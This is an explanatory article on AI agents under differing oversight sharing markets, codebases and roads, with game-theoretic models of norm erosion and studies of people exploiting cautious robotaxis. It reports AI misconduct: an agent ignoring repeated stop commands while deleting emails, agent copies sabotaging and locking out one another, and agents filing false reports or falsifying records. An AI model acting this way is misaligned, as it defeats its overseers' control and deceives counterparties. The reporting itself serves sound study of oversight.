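# Shared environments where AI agents under different oversight regimes interact

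## What does it mean for AI agents under different oversight to share an environment?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for a person or an organisation by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools or machinery, and observing the result. Such agents now buy goods, answer customers, write code and drive cars, increasingly alongside agents that belong to somebody else. Their owners control them in very different ways. Some agents wait for a manager's approval before spending money and leave a log for auditors, while others run for days with nobody watching. This raises a practical question for markets, roads, software projects and the web about whether rules of conduct that hold among closely supervised agents still hold when loosely supervised ones join them.

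Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that buys spare parts and needs a manager's approval to spend more than $5,000. It finds a second-hand motor for sale by a hobbyist, whose agent doesn't need permission for anything. The two agents agree on $6,200. The seller's agent can commit immediately, but the buyer's agent has to wait for the manager, who may not look until Monday. During this approval delay, the seller's agent can take another offer, raise the price, or claim, perhaps falsely, that there is a rival bidder. Human traders often handle such gaps with a customary rule that a price agreed in good faith stands for a reasonable time while the other side completes its paperwork. The manufacturer depends on that rule, but the hobbyist's agent loses little by ignoring it.

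Both sides of this case already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute analysis for the Australian government, reports that the company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters. Those agents still negotiate with people. On the hobbyist's side, the software developer Simon Willison points to a private individual whose agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. The spending limit is ordinary too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a payment above a predefined amount as an example of a step that should wait for a person's approval.

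A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the manufacturer or the hobbyist. A counterparty is the other side in a transaction or encounter. A shared environment is a market, road, codebase or network in which one agent's actions change what others can do. Agents in it can affect each other without communicating, for example by reading and writing the same files.

A norm is a rule of conduct that participants follow because they expect others to follow it and expect breaches to be penalized. Letting the price stand over the weekend is a norm. The $5,000 limit is an internal control, which would bind the manufacturer's agent even if no other buyer had one. Among people, much of the penalty for a breach comes through reputation and the possibility of redress. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the developer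 of the Claude models, warns that agents lack equivalents and "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

### The five parts of oversight

An oversight regime is the set of approvals, limits, monitoring, reporting duties and liability under which an agent operates. A principal can tighten one of these without tightening the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Approval rules determine which of an agent's steps must wait for a person. IMDA describes four arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In the second, the person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, and can take over at any time. In the third, which applies to the manufacturer's agent, only critical steps need approval. In the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit it afterwards. Approval can also become a formality, because people who see a long run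 of sound requests tend to approve the next one without much scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to decide.

Limits on authority fix what an agent can do whether or not anyone is watching, such as which systems it can reach, whether it may change records or only read them, and how much it may spend. Live monitoring means somebody can watch the agent at work and stop it. Support for this is uneven. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that 20 had a way to pause or stop the agent. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

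Reporting duties require a principal to tell a regulator, a business partner or the public what the agent did and what went wrong. Liability determines who pays, but a lawsuit cannot deter software, and Reid and colleagues add that dismissal has no effect on an agent with a transient identity. Liability therefore has to act on the principal, which gives the principal a reason to care about the other four parts.

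A tightly supervised agent works within set limits, and someone who is answerable for the agent checks its important actions beforehand or watches them live. A loosely supervised agent acts without prior checks, and its principal reviews its actions late, rarely or never. Most real agents have some features of both.

Harmony, the customer service agent of the American audio company SiriusXM, has defined authority to give refunds and defined paths for escalating a case, so its tightest controls are limits on authority. Human approval is usually much weaker in this type of business software. Staufer and colleagues found that companies configure such agents carefully but often let them run with no human involvement once deployed. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can work without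 it. For many business agents, public documents do not show whether anyone can monitor a single run. Responsibility is also divided between the platform provider, which cannot foresee every use, and the business, which cannot inspect the underlying model.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in January 2026, that individuals run on their own machines to manage files, email and accounts. OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* lists five modes the owner can choose from, ranging from blocking every command on the host machine to running every command without a prompt. The default for a single trusted owner is to run commands without prompts, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as "intentional UX", a deliberate convenience. The defaults are stricter about who can give the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown sender on most chat channels gets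 a pairing code and no answer. This protects the owner from strangers, but it doesn't protect a stranger who is the other party to a deal.

An owner may be unable to stop an OpenClaw agent even while watching it. Meta's alignment director saw an OpenClaw agent begin deleting emails in bulk and told it to stop three times within about two minutes, but it continued. Willison quotes the director describing how they couldn't stop it from a phone and ran to the computer. A private owner has no compliance department to report to, and ordinary law determines the owner's liability.

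A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers without a driver, is overseen in yet another way. It is an agent in the same sense, since it plans, acts, observes and repeats. Nobody approves a lane change, because the decision has to be made in a fraction of a second. But the car keeps to a permitted area, and remote staff can help when it gets stuck. In the United States, its operator reports crashes to the federal road-safety regulator and faces claims for damage. A robotaxi therefore acts with less prior approval than a cautious OpenClaw owner might demand, but its operator has far heavier duties afterwards.

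### Oversight, capability and alignment

An agent can be loosely supervised without being powerful or dangerous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a choice that developers make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They set out five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user may itself be an AI agent, so one agent can supervise another.

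Agents also differ in the range of things they can do, which is separate from how autonomous they are. A program that calls a calculator in the background has great autonomy but almost no power to affect anything, whereas an assistant with dozens of tools can affect a great deal but has little autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on architectural tactics for regulated contexts, adopts this distinction and notes that the literature still lacks a systematic account of how designers can adjust either property.

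In practice, an agent's autonomy and oversight are hard to separate from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, which measure how well an agent performs but not how much it involves its user. Principals may also give their better agents more freedom. In a comparison of closely and loosely supervised agents in real use, a difference in skill could therefore look like an effect of supervision.

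Agents under the same oversight can also differ in alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their principals and others would want. Anthropic put three copies of one Claude model to work on the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed, and no person stepped in during each four-hour run. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They killed each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code. How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model, even though all the agents were equally unsupervised. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater ability did not straightforwardly bring restraint, since the stronger Mythos models often locked the others out first and made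 peace later. The experiment had no supervised group, so it cannot show how much a human approver would have helped.

### Three tiers of common governance

An oversight regime belongs to one agent and its principal. When two agents interact, it also matters which rules bind both. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by minimum common governance, the strongest set of rules that binds every agent in an interaction.

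Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any requirements it chooses on all of them. For example, a company's help-desk agent might pass a ticket to the company's own booking agent. Trust is based on the organisation knowing where each agent came from.

Under federated governance, several organisations, whose interests may align or conflict, send agents into a shared environment under an agreed framework that the participants write together or a platform sets. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and the framework provides the remaining control through contract terms and common infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a shared framework.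 Their examples include pricing agents on Amazon's marketplace, the automated bidding of a Tesla battery in South Australia's electricity market, and open-source projects whose contributors use coding agents under a common licence and maintainers' review.

Open environments have no central governing body and no framework that covers both sides. Each organisation may control its own agent strictly, but it cannot assume anything about the counterparty, perhaps not even that the counterparty is an AI, so distrust is the sensible default. Some common rules can still develop if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, is an early piece of such infrastructure. It lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

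The manufacturer's and the hobbyist's agents fall into different tiers depending on where they meet, even though their capabilities and their oversight at home stay the same. On a marketplace that holds sellers to their quoted prices, they are under federated governance, and the platform can enforce the weekend rule. Over email, they are in the open. An organisation can also change tiers without deciding to. A service desk built for human customers faces an uncontrolled agent as soon as a customer sends one. The desk may not know this has happened, because 21 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

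Reid and colleagues' scheme leaves out some difficult cases, such as principals who break the rules they agreed to and personal agents that interact without an organisation on either side. Both cases matter for norms because a formal agreement shows which rules bind an agent, but not whether anyone follows them.

### Who deploys what in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people in online marketplaces, insurance, financial services and start-ups that supply agents, and found that firms use agents in two main ways. Internally, agents write code, do research and arrange schedules, and staff or automated tests can check the output. For external users, firms deploy narrow agents with strict guardrails, which extract information from submitted documents or answer queries from a handbook and refuse when they find no relevant source. Reputational and regulatory pressures encourage this approach.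 Most of the agent start-ups known to the institute also sell tightly scoped products, and it remained unclear what a flexible, highly autonomous public-facing agent would be useful for.

Unlike a company, a consumer can decide alone to use OpenClaw, with no risk department to persuade, whether or not they have thought about the risk. These agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. The typical mixed encounter today is therefore between a company's constrained agent and a private person's unconstrained one, much as in the motor example.

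This snapshot comes from conversations with selected firms and gives no proportions. The findings of Staufer and colleagues also correct it by showing that a firm's agent may be narrow and guarded and still act with nobody watching. Firms mostly keep their agents safe by limiting what the agents can do.

### What roads, exchanges and negotiations can show

There is little direct evidence on norms between agents under different oversight, partly because the encounters are new. Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connect agents to one another by design. Older settings have longer records. Automated cars have shared streets with human drivers for years, and trading programs with strict internal checks have traded on the same exchanges as programs with few. In negotiation experiments, researchers can change one side's authority or patience and measure the effect on the deal.

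The comparison has limits, partly because the participants differ. Human drivers fear injury and traders fear for their careers, but an AI agent fears neither, acts at machine speed and may exist in thousands of copies. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on a programming task, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If one such agent finds that pushing past a polite counterparty works, its copies may well find the same thing soon after, whereas a bad habit spreads more slowly among human drivers. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, though, where agents come from different developers and have different histories. Some human institutions should carry over better. Reid and colleagues name narrow permissions, audit trails, checks on business partners, and separate people to start and approve a transaction.

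Another weakness is that much of the data compares cautious participants with bold ones, or slow with fast, without varying oversight itself. These comparisons support a conclusion about oversight only if supervision makes an agent visibly slower or more cautious and others exploit that slowness or caution. A study of drivers who cut in front of careful robotaxis can test the second condition but not the first. The first may not always hold. For example, an agent with firm limits and heavy liability but no approval delay might give its counterparties nothing to exploit.

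## Why would a rule that works among supervised agents fail when others join?

The custom of letting an agreed price stand over a weekend survives only while enough traders expect others to honour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes how the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed this idea into an account of norms. On her account, people follow a norm only if they expect that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Each person has their own threshold for "enough", so someone who keeps promises in one market may break them in another.

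The encyclopedia's example is an honest community that outsiders enter. Residents respond to a single cheat with hostility and may exclude the cheat. But if a large group of thieves moves in, residents eventually stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest.

The collapse can be abrupt when agents follow a rule only while enough others do. Suppose 100 traders all hold their quoted prices open. Sixty do so only while at least 80% of the market does, and the other 40 only while at least half does. If 20 traders who never hold prices join, 83% of the market still complies, so the original 100 continue. If 30 join instead, compliance drops to 77% and the 60 stop. That leaves 40 compliant traders out of 130, or 31%, so they stop too. Nobody then follows the rule, although the newcomers make up less than a quarter of the market.

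When AI agents do the trading, their principals' expectations matter most, because the principals decide what the agents may do. An agent told to hold its prices may keep doing so long after its principal would have seen a reason to stop. Bicchieri argues that people, too, keep to a cooperative norm by default once they have learned it, until following it clearly does more harm than good. A norm can therefore outlast the conditions that supported it and harm those who still follow it.

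Thresholds explain how a norm unravels but not why newcomers would break it or why nobody would stop them. At least four things could explain that: some agents always give way, approvals take too long, buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, or too few participants report breaches. The numbers in the worked examples below illustrate where behaviour changes from one pattern to another and are not estimates for any real market.

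### Exploited restraint

Suppose agents from two companies want the same delivery slot, and one of them can either wait or push ahead. Pushing gains 10 if the other agent yields and loses 40 if it doesn't, because the two then clash and the pusher has to repair the damage. If the other agent yields with probability p, pushing gains 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

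Ordinary agents in this example yield 60% of the time, so pushing against them loses 10 on average. Some companies, which would be held responsible for any clash, then send agents that must always yield. Pushing against one of these gains 10 every time.

Whether pushing is worthwhile depends on whether the pusher can recognise bound agents. If it can't, it has to go by the average. When a share b of the population is bound, a random agent yields with probability 0.6 + 0.4b, which exceeds the 0.8 needed to make pushing worthwhile only when b is above one half. The first bound agents are therefore safe, but once they pass half the population, pushing is worthwhile against everyone, and ordinary agents suffer too. Just past that point, about one push in five still ends in a clash. If the pusher can recognise bound agents, it can target them, and pushing is worthwhile even when there is only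 one.

An exploitation window is the range of situations in which an agent gains by pushing ahead against an agent known to yield but not against others. In this example, the window covers situations where a clash would cause a loss of more than 15, because an agent then gains by pushing only against bound agents. If the loss would be less than 15, it gains by pushing even against ordinary agents, so restraint makes no difference to whether others push. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, derives such a window for drivers who cut in front of automated cars, assuming the drivers know for certain which cars must yield.

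A bound agent can deter others from pushing against it without becoming aggressive. If it yielded 79% of the time instead of always, an agent that pushed would lose 0.5 on average. This works when standing firm means refusing a discount, but a car can't hold its ground in one encounter out of five if that risks a collision. In such cases the deterrent has to come afterwards. For example, a log of the encounter might let the side that yielded claim compensation, which would need to exceed 10 if every claim succeeded or 20 if half did.

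Restraint can be a handicap, but it can also give others a reason to cooperate. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model both effects. In their model, people meet at random and use AI agents to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well if they cooperate but each does better by defecting. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an AI that can cooperate or defect, and sees the other's choice before playing. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other side will. Nobody can see which type another person is.

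In Ao and Wu's illustrative case, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both players cooperate. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half the population, because with fewer they don't trust one another enough. With a visible moral AI, some cooperation occurs whenever they make up more than one sixth. People who use a moral AI don't have to prove their good intentions, because the AI can't act otherwise.

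Selfish people can see the commitment too. In this example, when a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60% of those cooperators adopt the moral AI. Not counting satisfaction, adopters earn 1.0 on average, while selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher earnings become more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, where nobody has a reason to use the moral AI.

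Hiding the commitment some of the time reduces both its benefit and its damage. If each side can identify the other's AI only half the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population, so more of them remain than when the AI is always identifiable. By contrast, a moral AI that occasionally lets its user defect is slightly more attractive and stays in use at a lower share of cooperators, which prolongs the selection against them.

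A right to refuse partners can remove the problem. Ao and Wu find an equilibrium, a pattern of choices that nobody gains by changing alone, in which both types adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Everyone then earns 3, so selfish people have no advantage. The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this result, because other equilibria still favour selfish people. The model concerns the long-run spread of human preferences, and its AI follows a built-in rule with no human supervisor, so it can't be used to predict how quickly companies would abandon a cautious agent.

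If exploited restraint is the mechanism, others should treat a bound agent worse once they can recognise it. Researchers could test this by labelling only some agents while keeping all the agents' behaviour identical. If others pushed no harder against the labelled agents, that would count against the mechanism. The type of encounter also matters. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in games between language models, a trusting minority lost heavily in one game and slightly in several others.

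### Approval delay

How long an agent waits for approval depends on how busy the reviewer is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a note from a manufacturing systems course, derives a formula that applies to a single reviewer. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ and the reviewer clears them at an average rate μ, the mean time from request to decision, including the review, is 1/(μ − λ). The formula holds only when λ is below μ and there is no limit on how many requests can wait.

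Suppose a manager can clear an average of 60 requests an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, the mean time from request to decision is 6 minutes. If arrivals increase by 16%, to 58 an hour, the mean time rises fivefold, to 30 minutes.

Backlogs form because requests arrive in clusters and reviews vary in length. At 50 requests an hour, the manager has about ten spare minutes each hour to work through a backlog, and an average of 5 requests are waiting or under review. At 58 requests an hour, the manager has only about two spare minutes, and the average rises to 29. At 60 or more, the delay keeps growing for as long as requests continue at that rate.

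Without breaking any rule, loosely supervised agents can overwhelm the people who review other agents' actions. An agent that needs no permission can revise its offer as often as it likes, and each revision may require fresh approval on the other side. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster, or in greater numbers, than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. They describe it as a risk even when one organisation runs every agent.

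Delay alone does little harm while counterparties hold their offers open, but it becomes a problem when they stop. Suppose rival buyers that need no approval appear at random, twice an hour on average, and take any offer still available. If the manager handles requests in order, a supervised buyer loses one deal in six to these rivals when its mean delay is 6 minutes, and half when it is 30 minutes.

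At that point the buyer's principal has a strong reason to relax the checks. If the manager spent 30 seconds on each request instead of a minute, the rate would rise to 120 an hour, and the mean time at 58 requests an hour would fall to just under a minute. The arrival of loosely supervised agents can therefore reduce the supervision of agents that were already there, even if the company keeps its approval step.

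The company could save time more safely by letting its agents make the more routine half of their decisions within preset limits. The manager would then receive 29 requests an hour, and the mean time would be just under 2 minutes. A second reviewer who took half the requests would achieve the same. A marketplace could also require sellers to honour a quoted price for a set period, such as an hour, which would protect most slow buyers without requiring their managers to decide faster.

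The formula leaves out nights and weekends, when requests pile up with nobody reviewing them, and it assumes that the manager doesn't work faster when the queue is long. It also treats waiting only as a disadvantage, although needing someone else's permission can help a negotiator. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, recall Thomas Schelling's argument that delegating to an agent with different incentives can be a strategic advantage.

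If approval delay breaks a norm, agents that wait longer for approval should lose more deals, and the effect should be stronger where counterparties are free to move on. The explanation would fail if agents that waited half an hour lost no more deals than similar agents that waited a minute. It would also be much weaker if approval times stayed the same as the number of loosely supervised counterparties grew.

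### Adverse selection

Some supervision is invisible to the other side. A seller may pay staff to check every description its agent posts, but a buyer who sees only the listing can't tell it from one that nobody checked. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar problem in the used car market. The owner of a car knows whether it is good or bad, but a buyer knows only the average quality, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

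In the extreme case, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof supposes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality p or less. The average quality of these cars is p/2, so a buyer values them at 0.75p on average, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

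The same can happen with agents that differ in how carefully their principals check them. Suppose careful sellers' goods are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 80 to supply, partly because staff inspect them. Careless sellers' goods are worth 40 and cost 20. Buyers can't tell them apart and pay what the average item is worth. If c is the share of careful sellers, the price is 40 + 60c. Careful sellers can cover their cost of 80 only if they make up at least two thirds of the market.

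With 70 careful sellers and 30 careless ones, the price is 82 and everyone stays. If six more careless sellers join, the careful share falls to 66% and the price to 79.60. Careful sellers now lose 40 cents on each sale, so they leave. The price drops to 40, at which careless sellers still make a profit of 20. Each sale by a careful seller was worth 20 more to the buyer than it cost to supply, so if each of the 70 would have made one sale, the market loses 1,400 in value because six sellers joined. Akerlof makes the same point about dishonesty in general, counting the loss of the honest trade it drives out as well as what buyers lose by being cheated.

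This argument depends on supervision improving what the buyer receives. If a company's approvals protect only the company, they raise its costs without making its goods better. Cheaper rivals would then drive it out through ordinary competition, and buyers would have no reason to mind.

Supervised agents can also suffer adverse selection because they are slow. Suppose an agent offers an item for sale at 100 and needs approval to change the price. Before approval arrives, news makes the item worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability. Faster agents buy it at 100 when it is worth 110 and ignore it when it is worth 90. The seller loses 10 on each sale and never makes an offsetting gain.

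Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Guarantees move the risk from the buyer to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and licences certify a minimum level of skill. In the example, suppose sellers had to refund the 60 by which careless goods fall short. Buyers could then safely pay 100 to anyone. Both kinds of seller would make 20 a sale, so careful sellers would stay no matter how many careless ones joined.

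A refund is worth little if the buyer can't find the seller. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that allow people and firms to sue one another. They discuss registering each agent that makes contracts to a person or company legally accountable for its actions, or adopting a version of occupational licensing for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Akerlof adds that the certifying body in any such scheme must itself be credible.

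A label telling buyers which agents are supervised could help a careful seller get a fair price, but it might also mark the seller's agent as one that always gives in. A certificate could avoid this by confirming that a person inspects the goods and a company stands behind them, without revealing how far the agent may lower its price or how readily it concedes.

Prices can help test this mechanism. If buyers in a mixed market regularly paid more to supervised sellers, they could evidently tell them from the others, and hidden quality would be a poor explanation for supervised sellers leaving. If many careless sellers arrived and neither the price nor the share of careful sellers fell, that would also count against the mechanism.

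### Thinner enforcement

A norm can fail when newcomers don't report cheating, even if they are no more inclined to cheat than anyone else. Suppose cheating gains an agent 5 and the fine is 20. Only supervised agents report what they see, because their principals require it. If s is their share of the population, each breach is caught with probability 0.4s, so the expected fine is 8s. When every agent is supervised, the expected fine is 8, which is more than the gain from cheating. It falls to 5 when supervised agents make up 62.5% of the population, so a market of 100 supervised agents can admit 60 newcomers before the expected fine drops below the gain. With one more, any agent can expect to gain by cheating, including the supervised agents if their principals allow it.

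The newcomers stay silent because reporting takes effort and the benefit goes to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a second-order public goods problem, in which everyone wants wrongdoers punished but would rather somebody else did it. One proposed solution is a further norm of punishing those who fail to punish, but the same problem arises again because somebody has to enforce that norm too.

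Hadfield and Weingast (2012) offer a different answer in *What is Law?*, which models a seller who deals repeatedly with two buyers in a world without courts or police. Sometimes the seller can cut costs in a way that one buyer would consider a breach of contract. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. Each can refuse to trade for a period, at some cost to itself, but only the prospect of both refusing at once deters the seller.

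The buyers need a shared definition of wrongdoing, because each has private views about what counts as a breach and neither the seller nor the other buyer can guess them. In the model, a public institution with no power to punish anyone, such as a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, provides this definition. The buyers also need a reason to join a boycott over someone else's loss. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a buyer joins to show that the shared rules are still worth supporting. If a buyer keeps trading, the seller and the other buyer conclude that this buyer no longer supports the rules, and from then on nothing deters the seller.

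This kind of deterrence is fragile because it requires everyone to take part. If each of the two buyers independently has a 90% chance of joining, the seller faces a full boycott 81% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, that falls to 49%. If the boycott needed ten buyers, each with a 90% chance of joining, it would succeed only 35% of the time.

Loosely supervised agents may be especially unlikely to help enforce shared rules. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer joins a boycott to protect its own future trade, but an agent that enters a market for one purchase has no future trade to protect. Buyers also support the shared rules only if those rules condemn enough of the conduct they object to. Rules that companies wrote for corporate purchasing might do little for a hobbyist, who would then have little reason to help enforce them, even while behaving honestly.

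Heavier fines can make up for fewer reports. With a fine of 40 instead of 20, the norm in the example holds as long as supervised agents make up at least 31.25% of the population. Automatic detection can also help. If the platform detected just over a quarter of breaches from its own logs, the expected fine would exceed 5 even with a fine of 20 and no reports from agents.

Both remedies assume that the platform can collect the fines. If it collected only half of the original fines from loosely supervised agents, because some had vanished or had no money, their expected fine could never exceed 4. They would then gain by cheating even if nearly every other agent reported breaches. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might also erase or falsify records of their past behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that non-compliant agents file false reports against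 their competitors, so a large number of reports does not prove that enforcement works.

People often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which is a standard objection to theories that explain compliance only by punishment. AI agents might do the same if their training or instructions lead them to comply regardless of the penalty. Something other than enforcement would be affecting compliance if breaches stayed rare after detection fell well below the level needed to deter cheating, or if breaches rose while detection and fines stayed the same.

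Adverse selection can weaken enforcement. Consider again the market with 70 careful sellers and 36 careless ones, and suppose the careful sellers are the supervised agents that report breaches. They make up 66% of the market, enough to keep the expected fine above the gain from cheating. But they lose 40 cents on every sale, and when this drives them out, nobody is left to report breaches and the rule, which had worked until then, no longer deters them.

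## Do other drivers take advantage of cautious automated vehicles?

Many automated cars brake reliably when another driver cuts in, because their operators are held responsible for collisions. If other drivers notice this, a robotaxi could end up like the delivery agent that always yields and so keeps losing its slot. Traffic studies can test whether people exploit such caution, but not whether supervision causes the caution.

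### From one cut-in to a slower road

Song models a driver who wants to change lanes and squeeze in just ahead of another car. The driver moves first and the other car reacts, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The driver weighs the speed to be gained against the effort of the manoeuvre and the risk of a conflict. That risk depends on whether the other car is automated, because the driver knows that an automated car will brake at once to restore a safe distance, but assumes that a human will carry on at the same speed.

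If the car behind brakes, the two cars are too close for only a second or two. If it doesn't, they stay too close for the whole ten seconds that the driver looks ahead, and this outweighs the gain in speed. When Song solved the problem numerically, the driver accepted gaps as small as 12 metres in front of an automated car but needed about 23 metres in front of a human driver, so the exploitation window runs from 12 to about 23 metres.

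To estimate how often such gaps occur, Song assumes that they vary at random, with short gaps more common than long ones. The probability that a gap is between a and b metres long is e^(−λa) − e^(−λb), where λ increases with traffic density. With 30 cars per kilometre, each 5 metres long, λ is about 0.035, and about 21% of gaps are between 12 and 23 metres. But Song's traffic simulation uses limits of 10 and 30 metres, which include about 36% of gaps. The simulation therefore has considerably more opportunities for exploitation than the driver's own choices would justify.

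Exploitation also requires a human driver to meet an automated car. If m is the automated share of traffic and cars mix at random, the number of such meetings is proportional to m(1 − m). They are most common when half the cars are automated and rare when almost all or almost none are.

Each cut-in then slows the cars behind, because the first has to brake and so does the next. Song assumes that this disturbance takes 20 seconds to clear after an aggressive cut-in, compared with 2 seconds after an ordinary lane change. The model adds up these disturbances as a fraction ε and sets traffic speed to what it would be if the road were 1 + ε times as crowded.

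In the simulation, automating half the cars reduced the road's capacity by 7%, from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to about 1,300. Capacity was lowest when about 45% of cars were automated, and it exceeded the all-human level only when the automated share passed 85%.

All of this is theory and simulation. Song proves that exploitation must reduce capacity, but the proof assumes that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars. The loss ranges from about 1% if each disturbance lasts 5 seconds to about 9% if it lasts 25. The model also assumes that all human drivers know the yielding rule perfectly and are equally willing to use it. No human driver in the model brakes to let somebody in, which exaggerates the difference between human drivers and automated cars.

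### Whether people will exploit a machine

Song's driver treats people and machines differently only because they react differently. People may also treat a machine worse when they expect it to behave as a person would. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine online experiments. Almost 2,000 participants played short games for small sums of money against either an anonymous person or an AI. In the first four experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game, so participants faced similar behaviour whether they were told they were playing a person or an AI.

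In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then share the gains, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Yet slightly more of them had predicted cooperation from the AI (83%) than from a human (79%).

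Chicken is the game most like one driver cutting in front of another. If both players give way, each gets 70 points. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both push ahead, neither gets anything. Participants gave way to a human 69% of the time and to an AI 56% of the time. Given how often people yielded to each other, pushing ahead against a human would have earned 69 points on average, compared with about 55 for giving way. Many people therefore gave up money by yielding to another person, and fewer did so for an AI.

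Competitiveness doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the game Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other side to cooperate can beat it only by accepting a smaller payoff than cooperating would bring. People cooperated at similar rates with humans (86%) and AIs (80%) in that game. Guilt may explain more. In the ninth experiment, participants could take everything from a partner who had just risked its own payoff to help them. They did so to 57% of humans and 78% of AIs, and those who exploited an AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a human.

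These results point to a different problem from Song's. A car that sometimes refused to yield would deter Song's driver, who pushes in only because it is safe, but it might do less to deter someone who pushes in because a machine has no feelings to hurt.

The stakes were small, however, and nobody could be injured. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with new descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the Trust game, even though half of them knew that it was earning money for an institution. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The finding that people exploit AI is therefore least certain in Chicken, the game that most resembles traffic. The experiments also did not test whether people would exploit a machine if doing so harmed a particular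 person, such as a passenger who would be late.

The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from the earlier American experiments. In the Trust game, 66% of second players in Japan shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation in Japan was almost the same with humans and AIs, at 41% and 42%, whereas in the United States it was 49% with humans and 36% with AIs.

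Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The two countries clearly differed in the Trust game, though a small effect in Japan remains possible. Drivers in Tokyo and Phoenix might therefore treat a robotaxi quite differently, even if it drives the same way in both cities.

### What drivers do on real roads

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, publishes recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long. They found 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a human-driven car nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres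 in front of the human-driven car. The difference was similar when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

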